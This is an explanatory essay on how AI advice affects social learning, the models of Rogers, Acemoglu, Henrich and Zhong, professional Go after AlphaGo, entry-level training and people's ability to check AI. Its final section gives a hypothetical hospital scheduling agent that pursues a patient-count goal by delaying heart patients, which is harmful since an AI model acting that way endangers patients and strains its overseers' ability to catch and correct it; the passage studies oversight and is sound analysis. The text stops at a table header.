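Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a solution to the paradox. A *critical social learner* copies first, then tries individual learning if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Critical social learners therefore put effort into individual learning only when they need to, and they replace outdated behaviour with something that works. Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. It can compete with the alternatives unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying takes much more effort than individual learning. In a simulation in *Rogers paradox a solution*, critical learners came to make up almost the whole population and did better than individual learners would have.

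Collins and colleagues tried this remedy and several others in the simulation with AI.

| Change to the simulation | Effect on the long-run share of adapted people |
|---|---|
| The AI is available only when it is likely to do better than the person | None: it stays at 0.58 |
| People check the AI's answer and work it out themselves if it fails | Rises, but by less if the world changes very fast |
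| The AI updates more often, and people check its answers | Rises up to a point, then levels off |
| The AI also finds things out itself, cheaply and reliably | Rises substantially |
| The AI also finds things out itself, cheaply but often wrongly | Falls, unless people check its answers |

Choosing beforehand whether to ask the AI helps the individual and greatly reduces reliance on the AI, but it makes no difference to the population. People still copy the AI whenever that looks like the better option, so copying increases until it loses its advantage.

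Checking an AI's answer after copying it gives people a second chance when it is wrong. If the AI is right 58% of the time, and people succeed on their own in 62.7% of the cases where it fails, they end up with the right behaviour about 84% of the time. The AI then learns from these better-informed people and improves too. With the same survival rate, repeating the calculation until it settles gives a long-run share with the right behaviour of about 89%, instead of 58%.

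This simulation assumes that people can always tell, without effort, whether the AI's answer worked. A cook can taste the soup, but a patient may not know for years whether advice about cholesterol was any good. In Le's model, checking an answer lowers a person's payoff. If learning the answer first-hand lowers it by 0.3, checking is worthwhile as long as it lowers it by less than 0.21. When checking lowers it by only 0.05, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93, and people have no reason to return to accepting answers blindly in numbers large enough to erase the gain. Tools that make it easy to compare an AI's answer with its source could therefore help even people who never use them, by improving what later AI systems learn.

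*Cumulative culture* is more complex than a single right answer. It means knowledge and skill that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. In *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, Ehn and Laland (2012) modelled it as a series of improvements, such as sharpening a stone to make an axe, then drilling a hole in it, then adding a handle. Rogers' paradox also appears in this model, because a population made up only of copiers eventually has nothing left to copy.

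Critical learning isn't stable in the basic version of their model, in which every improvement is worth the same. A copied solution is never good enough to stop at, so people do best by copying and then always trying to improve the result. Ehn and Laland call such people "individual refiners". A programmer who accepts AI-written code as soon as it runs is behaving like a critical learner, while a refiner would go on to look for a better design. People who stop at the first working answer can keep up with a changing world, but they may add little for the next generation to build on.

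### When asking the AI weakens learning

In the simulations so far, people who rely on the AI remain just as good at learning on their own. Collins and colleagues also tried a version in which each question a person asks the AI reduces their chance of successful individual learning by a tenth. Someone who starts with a 62.7% chance has about a 30% chance after seven questions.

When asking the AI weakens people's ability to find answers themselves, even a population that checks every answer does worse than it would without this effect. People still notice when the AI is wrong, but they are less able to find the right answer. The AI learns from these less capable people, so its answers get worse too. When people in the simulation could also copy one another, which carried a larger penalty than asking the AI but did not reduce their ability, they gradually switched to doing that and the population's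 knowledge stayed high. In another simulation, phasing out the AI let the population recover.

The one-tenth penalty is an assumption, and a very harsh one if it applies to every question. The equations don't allow practice to restore the lost ability, whereas Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation allows full recovery. This version also leaves out the finding from the chatbot trials that some uses of AI leave people better at a task. On the other hand, the switch to human teachers may happen too easily. In the model, people switch because AI users do visibly worse, but real people don't always notice that they aren't learning. The game players, for example, overrated their unaided play after using AI.

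### How general knowledge could disappear

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reaches a more alarming conclusion than Rogers did. In its model, people can end up much worse off than if the AI had never existed.

The model distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge* is useful to many people, such as how a disease works or what a government bond is. *Context-specific knowledge* concerns one person's situation, such as a patient's symptoms or how much money an investor can afford to lose. A good decision needs both, and in the simplest version of the model, it succeeds only if the person gets both right. With an 80% chance of getting the general part right and a 60% chance of getting the specific part right, a person succeeds 48% of the time. If AI advice raises the 60% to 90%, the person succeeds 72% of the time. But if the chance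 of getting the general part right later falls to 20%, the success rate drops to 18%, even with the same advice.

People often acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug wants to fix her own system, but she also learns something about the software that would mostly help other people if she wrote it up. In the model, the population is so large that a person's contribution to shared knowledge makes no difference to their own decisions, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to work.

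General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases appear and technology changes. If X is how precisely people know the general facts, then:

next period's X = 1 / [Σ² + 1 / (X + new contributions)]

Here Σ² (sigma squared) measures how much the world changes each period. Suppose it is 1. Even perfect knowledge today would leave X at only 1 next period. If X is 1/2, people must contribute another 1/2 every period to keep it there. If they contribute nothing, X falls to 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5.

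An accurate AI that advises people on their own situations can start the following sequence:

1. People's own effort adds less to what the AI has already told them, so they put in less.
2. They produce less general knowledge as a by-product, and the existing stock goes out of date faster than they replace it.
3. With less general knowledge to apply, learning about one's own situation becomes less useful, so people cut their effort again.
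4. Effort and general knowledge both approach zero. The AI still describes each person's situation accurately, but nobody knows enough to use the description.

Acemoglu and colleagues call the end point *knowledge collapse*. Each person in their model makes the best choice given the knowledge others have left behind, but these choices harm those who come later. This happens even though nobody in the model is lazy or suffers from automation bias.

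### The conditions for collapse

Collapse can become a trap only if people's effort responds very strongly to its reward. Effort would have to fall by more than 4% when the reward for a little extra effort falls by 1%, which economists call an elasticity above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% drop in the reward would cut effort by about a third.

The number comes from the case where general knowledge is already scarce. Keeping X steady then takes effort proportional to X², while people's actual effort is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. Suppose the elasticity is 6 and X halves. The effort needed falls to a quarter, but actual effort falls to an eighth, so X keeps falling. If the elasticity were 2, actual effort would fall only to a half, which is more than enough for X to recover.

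With an elasticity below 4, better AI still lowers the long-run level of general knowledge, but any remaining knowledge is enough to start a recovery. Above 4, the model has a tipping point, and a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses it all instead of keeping a high level. More accurate AI raises the amount a society needs to start with. Beyond a certain accuracy, no starting amount is enough, and even a society with a high level of general knowledge loses it all.

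The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate the elasticity for any real group. Acemoglu and colleagues think effort is steadier in fields such as medicine, where everyone has to complete years of training. An elasticity of 4 seems high for people who also study to pass exams or keep a licence. The required elasticity is higher still if general contributions fall more slowly than effort. For example, if halving effort cut contributions by only about 29%, the elasticity would have to exceed 8.

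Pooling knowledge helps prevent collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into "islands" whose members share general knowledge only with each other. Larger islands, which could represent better search engines, forums or professional networks, always make people better off, because each person's effort helps more people and everyone has more to build on. But pooling has diminishing returns, and once islands are very large, each tenfold increase in their size adds only a roughly fixed amount to the AI accuracy that a society can tolerate without collapse.

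AI could also improve pooling by summarising what millions of people know. Even when the model includes this, general knowledge still disappears as accuracy increases, unless pooling improves extremely fast. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a combined version back to them. In this setup, if the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of conditions. AI systems specialised in a local area or a topic do reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

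### Making AI less accurate on purpose

The model suggests that AI accuracy has a best level, which MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls a "sweet spot". Better advice helps people straight away, but each further improvement helps less, while general knowledge matters more as it gets scarcer. Beyond some point, the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice, even where the elasticity is too low for a collapse trap.

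Acemoglu and colleagues therefore analyse a two-stage policy. The government first withholds personalised AI advice, so that people have to learn for themselves and rebuild the stock of general knowledge. It then allows the advice but permanently caps its accuracy at the best level, adding random noise if necessary. A society that already has enough general knowledge could skip the first stage.

This policy is much harder to defend in practice than in the model. A hospital would have to give patients worse advice than it could, so that future doctors would know more. The calculation compares average welfare over an endless future, so the harm from any temporary ban doesn't change the result, however many people suffer it. The ban also works only if people still know enough to rebuild the stock of knowledge without AI.

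The cap would also have to be fairly precise. When pooling is very good and collapse is possible, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse. A regulator who set the cap a quarter too high could therefore cause the collapse it was meant to prevent, and nobody knows how to measure either level. Better pooling carries no such risk in the model. People contribute too little general knowledge because others get the benefit, so paying them to contribute would address the cause more directly.

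### What the model leaves out

Everyone in the model lives for one period, makes one decision about effort and has the same motives. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap and that some people produce general knowledge as their main work. Robbins compares these people to grandmothers, who in every human population that anthropologists have studied remain productive after their childbearing years and help younger relatives survive. Senior doctors who write guidelines and engineers who maintain documentation have a similar role, and they don't do this work to get better advice about their own situation. If even a few such people keep contributing when everyone else stops, general knowledge can't fall to zero.

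The objection is mathematically correct, but a small steady contribution may support only a low level of knowledge. It also depends on each generation producing new "grandmothers", which is doubtful if juniors delegate to AI the work that would have made them experts.

The model also leaves out people who enjoy learning for its own sake. Their effort wouldn't fall just because an AI gave good advice, so they would make learning less sensitive to its reward and collapse less likely. How much they would help depends on the subject, since many people enjoy astronomy but far fewer are likely to enjoy tracking down faults in accounting software.

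In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer thinks the model understates the danger because markets already reward predictions about individuals more than the slow work of checking and sharing knowledge. The essay gives no measurements, but it points out that the model ignores how companies can profit from keeping knowledge private.

The model assumes that each generation can use the whole stock of general knowledge without studying it. This makes the model too optimistic, because stored knowledge is useless if nobody learns how to use it, as happened with Egyptian hieroglyphs.

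It may be too pessimistic in assuming that the AI supplies only context-specific knowledge, which people must then combine with general knowledge themselves. An AI that knows both a patient's symptoms and the medical literature can recommend a treatment that helps the patient, even if the patient understands neither. People's general knowledge could then shrink a lot before their decisions got worse. But they would be relying on the AI's general knowledge, which would also go out of date unless someone or something kept adding to it.

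### If AI makes the discoveries

Both models assume that AI only passes on what people have discovered. That assumption became less realistic in 2026, when AI systems made major mathematical discoveries. Collins and colleagues found that an AI that learns easily and reliably for itself can substantially raise a population's knowledge, even if people never check its answers.

Acemoglu and colleagues address this in an extension on *synthetic data*, which AI generates without relying on human learning. They accept that AI can produce new results where a computer can check them, as in board games, the search for faster algorithms and formal proofs. They are more doubtful about subjects where checking is slow or expensive, because an AI that trains on its own unchecked output may repeat its mistakes.

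In the extension, AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge every period, so knowledge can't collapse to zero. More accurate personal advice still lowers the long-run level of general knowledge by discouraging human effort, so Acemoglu and colleagues say their main conclusions hold as long as synthetic data can't fully replace human knowledge.

They concede more than this suggests, because X can stay high without any human contribution if AI adds enough. In the earlier example, where Σ² is 1 and X can't exceed 1, X with no human contribution settles at about 0.27 if AI adds 0.1 each period, 0.62 if it adds 1, and 0.92 if it adds 10. The result therefore depends on how much AI contributes, which the model takes as given. The model also treats that contribution as unrelated to the accuracy of the AI's personal advice, although the same advances could improve both. If AI's discoveries grew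 fast enough as it improved, general knowledge could rise while human effort fell.

This would prevent the collapse described in the paper without preserving human skill, because the equation counts anything an AI discovers as knowledge everyone can use, whether or not anybody understands it. Most subjects also have no equivalent of a proof checker. An AI can't settle by computation alone whether a new teaching method works or why customers have stopped visiting a shop. Someone has to go and find out, or an AI has to be able to run the experiment.

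### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The most direct evidence on shared knowledge comes from websites where people contribute for free. Programmers ask and answer questions publicly on Stack Overflow, so one person's solution stays available to everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity on the site fell as people turned to AI for the same help. They also cite a 2025 study by Liang Lyu and colleagues, which found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute for an article.

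Both results fit the step in the model where people stop producing general knowledge as a by-product. The Wikipedia result is more informative in one respect, because it compares subjects that ChatGPT covers well with those it covers less well, and a general decline in volunteering would probably have affected both.

Still, activity is a poor measure of knowledge. If people stop asking how to sort a list in Python, which others answered years ago, programmers as a whole know no less than before. It would matter much more if people stopped posting solutions to new problems, such as a bug in software released last month. Acemoglu and colleagues say only that the site is "arguably" generating less new knowledge, and the MIT Stone Center calls the evidence from both sites "suggestive".

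Some of the missing knowledge may also have moved into private conversations with chatbots. When a programmer solves a new bug with a chatbot, the conversation may contain the solution she would once have posted publicly. If the AI company trains on that conversation, other users may benefit, but people who don't use that AI can't read, correct or build on the solution. Counting posts can't show whether knowledge was lost or became private.

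Researchers could get closer to an answer by tracking new problems, such as faults in recently released software, and recording how long each takes to get a correct public solution. They could also test Le's prediction that AI systems give more outdated answers in fast-changing fields where people have stopped writing in public. If new problems still get public solutions just as fast, the fall in activity may have removed mostly repetition. If solutions take longer and AI answers in those fields become more outdated, that would be much stronger evidence that people are no longer replacing the knowledge they use.

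## How skills build up or decline from one generation to the next

Rogers' model assumes that copiers reproduce a behaviour exactly, but most skills are harder to pass on. Someone who learns to make fishing nets by watching the best net-maker in the village will probably make worse nets, and if every generation fell a little short of its teachers, the skill would eventually disappear. Yet people have kept many difficult skills for thousands of years and improved them. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) proposes an explanation that depends on how many people are trying to learn.

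### Copying the best person

In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous one. Most end up worse than that person. A few end up better, through luck, a useful mistake or an experiment that happens to work, and the next generation copies the best of them. Average skill changes by this amount each generation:

average change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

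- α (alpha) is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy. It is larger for skills that are hard to learn.
- β (beta) is how widely learners' results vary.
- N is the number of people learning the skill, any of whom might become the person the next generation copies. Its natural logarithm, ln N, grows slowly, from 6.9 for 1,000 people to 8.5 for 5,000.
- 0.577 is a mathematical constant. It comes from the lopsided curve Henrich used for learners' results, in which a few people do much better than the rest.

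On average, the best of N learners is β × ln N above the mean, where β measures how much their results vary. That lead grows when more people learn or when their results vary more. The next generation copies the best learner imperfectly, so it loses much of the lead. Variation helps, even though much of it comes from mistakes, because people can ignore the failures and copy the best result.

Suppose α is 8, β is 1 and 5,000 people are learning (these numbers are invented to illustrate the formula). Each learner has about one chance in 3,000 of surpassing the expert, so one or two of the 5,000 usually will, and average skill rises by 1.09 per generation. With only 1,000 learners, usually nobody surpasses the expert, and average skill falls by 0.52 per generation. The break-even point is about 1,670 learners. People in both populations are equally intelligent and practise equally, so the difference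 comes only from the number of learners.

Henrich also considered people who sometimes learn from their parents instead of the best person available. This slows both improvement and decline but does not change the break-even point.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than people across the strait in mainland Australia. People walked to Tasmania from the mainland about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich argued that the Tasmanians had lost, or had never developed, bone tools, nets, fishhooks, barbed spears, tools with handles and fitted winter clothing.

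Bone tools left the clearest record. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools got somewhat better over the same period.

Henrich argued that isolation reduced N, perhaps to about 800 people for any one skill. He thought this was enough to maintain simple skills but not the hardest ones, which would explain why some tools improved while others vanished. He rejected the idea that a cold maritime climate had made the missing tools useless, because people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, fished with nets and hunted with bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. The Fuegians also had regular contact with larger groups to the north.

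Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute most of this. They say bone points are the only artefacts that archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder. If a shrinking population loses its most difficult skills first, bone points should have been among the last to go. Henrich thinks people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing. If so, the Tasmanians lost a more complex skill, but the evidence is indirect.

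Vaesen and colleagues also object to the model itself. In small societies, children learn many skills from their parents, and if people copy only their parents or the majority, population size no longer matters. The model also treats learners' ability as fixed, but a community that noticed its nets getting worse could practise more.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that population size matters in the model as long as people sometimes copy someone successful. They cite evidence that children in small societies learn first from their parents and then from others who do better. They leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and say that little depends on that one case.

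Comparisons between societies haven't settled whether larger populations develop more complex technology. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and only two found that population size mattered. Henrich and colleagues answer that several of these studies counted only the people living in a place, while the model concerns everyone who shares knowledge, including neighbours. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found support for the theory in a comparison of 40 farming and herding groups, where larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Mark Collard later worked on the critique by Vaesen and colleagues.

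*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after learning from earlier participants' planes. When each person learned from one earlier plane, the planes flew further over the generations. People who could learn from two or four had better examples available, but their planes didn't improve. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra planes had overloaded their memory. A larger population may therefore help only if learners can pick out the best example and have time to study it.

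The Tasmanian case is weak evidence for the model, but the mechanism is plausible where people can see who is best and try to learn from them, as programmers and surgeons often can.

### Adding AI to Henrich's model

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) extend the model to people who learn with AI. They distinguish AI use that *replaces* the learner's work, where the AI produces most of it and the use is close to delegation, from use that *supports* it, where learners ask for suggestions but do most of the work themselves.

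Both uses are assumed to reduce α, because AI helps people get closer to the expert's level. Both also reduce β, because people who use the same AI tend to produce similar results, as in the short-story experiment by Doshi and Hauser. Replacement reduces α and β more than support does. In the main comparison, replacement halves α and β, while support cuts α by 20% and β by 5%.

The table applies these percentages to the invented example, with 5,000 learners.

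| | α | β | Average learner's distance below the expert | Learners who surpass the expert | Average change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 1 | 7.4 | 1.7 | +1.09 |
| AI replaces the learner's work | 4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 1.7 | +0.55 |
| AI supports the learner's work | 6.4 | 0.95 | 5.9 | 5.9 | +2.24 |

With replacement, as many people surpass the expert as without AI, but their lead is only about half as large because everyone's results are closer together. Improvement is therefore half as fast. With support, more than three times as many people surpass the expert, and their lead is nearly as large as without AI.

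Replacement still looks better at first. If two separate populations copy the same expert, the one using replacement is 2.1 points ahead in the first generation, but the one using support overtakes it in the third. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, where only 10% of people used AI at the start, support took 18 generations to overtake replacement. A generation here means one round of learning, which could be much shorter than a human generation.

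How much support helps depends heavily on how hard the skill is. Zhong and colleagues' simulations start with an easier skill (α of 1, β of 0.5 and 1,000 people), for which the formula gives a rise of 2.74 per generation without AI, 2.76 with support and 1.37 with replacement. Support therefore makes almost no difference. For a very hard skill, with α at 15 and the other numbers as in the table, skill declines in all three cases, by 5.9 per generation without AI, 3.4 with support and 3.0 with replacement. Replacement can thus slow the loss of a skill that people were already failing to pass on.

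In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, replacement held back larger populations more than smaller ones. Their formula implies the same pattern, because the benefit of variety is β multiplied by a number that grows with population size, N, so a cut in β reduces the benefit more in a larger population. Both results contradict their remark that a larger population leaves more room for replacement because it can tolerate losing some variety.

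### Why replacement spreads, and when groups can resist it

In this model, each person compares themselves with someone they meet at random. The more skilled the other person is, the more likely the first is to adopt their way of using AI. When everyone can copy the same expert, people using replacement end up an average of 3.7 points below the expert, and people using support 5.9 points below. Replacement therefore looks better in almost any comparison, and it eventually takes over in a fully mixed population.

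The drawback of replacement affects everyone. Suppose half of the 5,000 learners use support and half use replacement. On average, the best learner using support will beat the old expert by about 1.6 points, and the best learner using replacement will beat the expert by only about 0.2. Everyone in the next generation can copy the better of the two, so people who use replacement benefit from improvements that mostly come from people using support. As more people switch to replacement, fewer of those improvements appear.

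Competition between groups can change this outcome. Biologists call it *group selection* when a trait spreads because groups that have it do better than other groups, even if it puts individuals at a disadvantage within their own group. Here, the groups don't have to die out or conquer one another, because people can adopt the habits of a more successful group.

Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. At the start, one group had no AI, one had a few people using support, and one had a few using replacement. People learned expert skills only within their own group but could sometimes copy a way of using AI from outsiders. In one run, 85% of the encounters in which people could copy AI use were reserved for members of the same group. The support group pulled ahead, and its method spread to the others. When the researchers varied this percentage over many runs,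 support reliably won only above about 90%. At lower percentages, replacement spread in from outside before the benefits of variety had built up.

Most workplaces would find that condition hard to meet. A law firm might train its juniors in its own way for years, but the juniors would still see friends at other firms finishing work faster with AI. Groups that rely on the same chatbot may also produce similar work even if they never meet. Zhong and colleagues recommend keeping organisations distinct and training specialised AI systems on different data, so that a good approach has time to show results somewhere.

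Nobody has tested these predictions on real groups. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that even Henrich's original model lacks strong empirical validation. They also acknowledge that they treat AI's effects on learning as constant, though developers might make its output more varied. They leave out the possibility that AI shortens each round of learning, which could outweigh the smaller gains per round.

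The model's definition of skill is a more serious problem. In the model, whatever a person achieves with AI counts as their skill, and the next generation can learn from it. If that person can't do the work alone, others can copy the finished product but can't learn how to make it. The model may therefore underestimate the harm from replacement. On the other hand, the model leaves out one of the main ways AI could improve human skill, because its AI never finds anything better than what the expert already knew.

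### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go shows what can happen when AI improves on what experts teach. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and professionals had centuries of accumulated advice on how to do it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had learned partly by playing millions of games against itself, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Some of its moves contradicted what professionals taught.

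Human Go play improved, but not immediately after AlphaGo's debut. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared professionals' moves with those an AI recommended and found that the gap hardly changed at first. It narrowed significantly only after open-source programs and analysis tools became available, which let players test their own moves and see how the AI rated the alternatives. Players had also had more time to adapt by then, so the tools may not explain all of the improvement.

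The improvement came mostly in the first 50 moves, and moves 51 to 140 showed no similar gain. Openings are the easiest part of the game to memorise, so players may have learned better sequences without understanding the game much better.

More recent work suggests that the change went beyond openings. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo, an open-source Go program, to estimate who would end up controlling each part of the board, then added stones at random to see which areas changed together. They call the overall strength of these connections "strategic tension". It is high when one move can affect several unresolved fights at once.

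Go professionals since 2016 have kept tension higher than their predecessors did, especially in the middle of the game, at close to the level of a strong Go program. They seem more willing to leave fights unresolved while they play elsewhere. Tension doesn't measure skill, since beginners create more of it than masters and random moves create the most. Cerioli and colleagues argue that modern professionals' tension comes from coordinating the whole board, whereas beginners' comes from scattered local fights. Professionals make more errors as fights accumulate, while the strongest programs keep their error rates low, so people have learned to play more complex positions without learning to handle them as well as those programs do.

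AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation, because tension began rising after 2008, years before AlphaGo. Weaker Go programs had started to improve by then, but professional Go was also changing in other ways. Tension rose fastest from 2016 to 2019, then settled at a higher level than before AlphaGo.

AlphaGo's effect on Go openings looks smaller over a longer period. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) used more than four centuries of records of professional games to study how openings changed as players gained new ways to share information. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes from this record that superhuman AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption. The variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AI, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones.

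The merging of player groups is relevant to Zhong and colleagues' argument because it shows that variety can fall when group boundaries weaken, with or without AI. Researchers therefore can't attribute all the similarity they find among AI users to AI. In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that groups of players who had received more AI feedback used a narrower range of openings (a correlation of −0.59). Players chose how much feedback to get, so the correlation can't show that the feedback caused the narrowing.

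Less variety is also not necessarily a loss in a game where some openings are better than others. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research that linked AI to better and more original moves, and other research that found players converging on fewer patterns. Both could be true if players first tried many new ideas and then settled on those that worked.

The best Go players still need help to compete with the best programs. In *go lives*, Lantz describes a match in which Shin Jinseo, the top human player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo, roughly equal to one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the next two.

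Go is an unusually favourable case for learning from AI. Professionals can't use AI during tournament games, so they have to learn from it well enough to play without it, and they find out within hours whether they have succeeded. They also spend years learning the game before they can play professionally. An office worker who never has to work without AI has much less reason to learn from it.

### Passing on strategies that machines found

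Professionals can learn from a program they study every day. For the gain to last over generations, they would also have to teach what they learned to people who never used the program. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether people can do this.

In one experiment, 1,155 adults played a puzzle that gave them ten moves through a network of connected positions, with each move gaining or losing points. The obvious strategy was to avoid losses and collect 200 points per move, for a maximum of 2,000. A better strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points each, which opened a route to moves worth 400 points and could bring the total to 2,650. People rarely find this strategy because they tend to avoid immediate losses.

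Brinkmann and colleagues divided the participants into 30 populations, each with five "generations" of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were computer programs that had trained on 1,000 networks and found the better strategy in under five minutes. Players in each later generation saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, repeated that player's moves and tried the network themselves. They then solved new networks, and their solutions became the examples for the next generation.

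Only one of the 600 people in the human populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that started with machines, people learned it readily, and in nine of the 15, people were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. Between 30% and 50% of players in those 15 populations could describe the idea of accepting losses in their own words, so many understood it and weren't just repeating moves.

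The other six populations lost the strategy. In the first generation after the machines, people in the machine-started populations scored about 405 points more than people in the human ones. By the last generation, the difference had fallen to 229 points. The experiment ended there, so we can't tell whether the advantage would have levelled off or disappeared. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that larger populations would be less likely to lose a strategy by chance, which fits Henrich's model.

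Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can last in human culture if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and can see that it works. All three conditions were hard to meet at once. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help, but strategies that needed long, precise sequences of moves were too difficult to pass on. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, is an example of a discovery that people use without learning. Its predictions are extremely useful, but according to the researchers, they haven't yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

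The experiment also made learning easier than it often is outside a laboratory. Players saw accurate scores, and 87% chose to learn from the highest scorer they were shown, whereas a new teacher or doctor may have no such scores to go by. The participants were adults who spent about 14 minutes on the study, and the machines were present only at the start, so nobody could have a machine solve a puzzle for them. A version that let every generation choose between learning the strategy and having a machine play would show whether people still learn it when they don't have to.

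### Entry-level work as training

In both Henrich's model and the network experiment, every learner has access to someone skilled. In many professions, people get that access by being hired. Junior lawyers draft routine contracts and junior programmers fix small bugs, while more experienced colleagues correct their mistakes. This work is useful to the employer, so it helps pay for the training.

AI can disrupt this arrangement even if juniors remain just as eager to learn. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $80,000 a year and does routine work worth $60,000. The firm accepts the net cost of $20,000 because it expects to need experienced staff later. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the trainee saves the firm only $5,000, and the net cost of training rises to $75,000. A rival could also hire the trainee away as soon as the training ends, so each firm has a reason to let others pay for the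 training.

In a 2025 model by the economist Enrique Ide, young workers work alongside experienced people and pick up practical knowledge that is hard to write down. Firms automate more entry-level work than is best for society because they don't take full account of what future workers would have learned from it. Output rises at first, but later generations are less skilled, and growth can slow. AI assistants partly make up for this by helping people who never acquired the skills, although they may also give juniors less reason to acquire them. Firms that train workers as a fallback for when AI fails, as in Singh and colleagues' model, would automate less, but only as far as their own needs justified it.

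Fewer entry-level jobs mean fewer learners, the N in Henrich's formula. A modest cut does limited damage because the formula uses the logarithm of N. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites a fall of nearly 20% in young developers' employment. If the number of learners fell by the same share, the rise in the invented example would shrink from 1.09 to 0.87 per generation. An 80% fall would turn the rise into a decline. The number of learners may have fallen by less than employment, since some of the people affected may have learned to program elsewhere.

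University enrolment also affects N, but with a delay. A student who decides against computer science this year would not have started work for several years, so a fall in enrolment could reduce the number of trainees long after employers have started hiring again. Enrolment and hiring figures do not measure how much the remaining trainees learn, which matters more in the formula. If the number of learners fell from 5,000 to 1,000, cutting α by about 20% would keep skill rising as fast as before.

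Vaesen and colleagues argue that when a society divides up its work, fewer people learn each craft, but they can spend more time on it and master harder techniques. A profession with far fewer juniors could therefore keep its skills if those juniors got more practice and closer supervision than juniors do today. Employers would have to pay for that training, while AI did the routine work that used to help cover its cost.

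## Whether people can still check AI

As AI takes over a profession's routine work, the people who remain spend more of their time checking it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to book appointments and tells it to see as many patients as possible. The agent starts pushing back people with heart trouble, because their appointments take longer. To put this right, someone at the hospital has to:

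- notice that something is wrong
- understand what the agent is doing and why
- judge whether seeing as many patients as possible is the right goal
- have the power to overrule the agent or switch it off.

People can notice some errors without any practice at the task, such as an empty waiting room. To notice that the wrong people are waiting, they need to know what an urgent referral looks like, and a clerk who used to book appointments by hand would probably spot the problem sooner.

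Understanding an error seems to depend most on practice. The airline pilots noticed faulty instruments but often failed to diagnose them, and programmers who had learned a new library with a chatbot fell furthest behind on debugging.

Judging the agent's goal depends partly on values, so a patient may do it as well as a scheduler. But people who don't know the work may not see what the goal leaves out. Employers give people the authority to overrule the agent regardless of practice, but skill affects whether people use it. A clerk who can't tell whether the agent has made a mistake will hesitate to overrule it.

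### How a better checker can leave weaker staff

Gan and Gan model how people notice errors, the part of oversight that is easiest to measure. In their model, an organisation's staff look for one kind of error with help from an automated checker, as a software company's staff might when reviewing code changes. The staff's verification capacity is their skill at finding errors without the checker, and it can be high for one kind of error and low for another.

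The staff have three sources of evidence: signs that anybody could read, such as a program that crashes, their own skill, and the checker. The model adds these together:

share of errors caught = Φ(√(0.25 + skill + checker) − 1.645)

The 0.25 represents the signs anyone could read, and 1.645 sets the threshold so that 5% of sound work is wrongly flagged. Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve, which turns the result into a share between 0 and 1. The weakest checker in the example counts for 2.25 and the strongest for 16.

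Skill fades by 15% each period. The organisation can restore it by leaving some routine work to people as practice, or by paying for training. The organisation knows that skill fades, and it bears the full cost of every error that gets through. The table shows what the organisation does after the checker has worked without a break for a long time.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
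|---|---|---|---|
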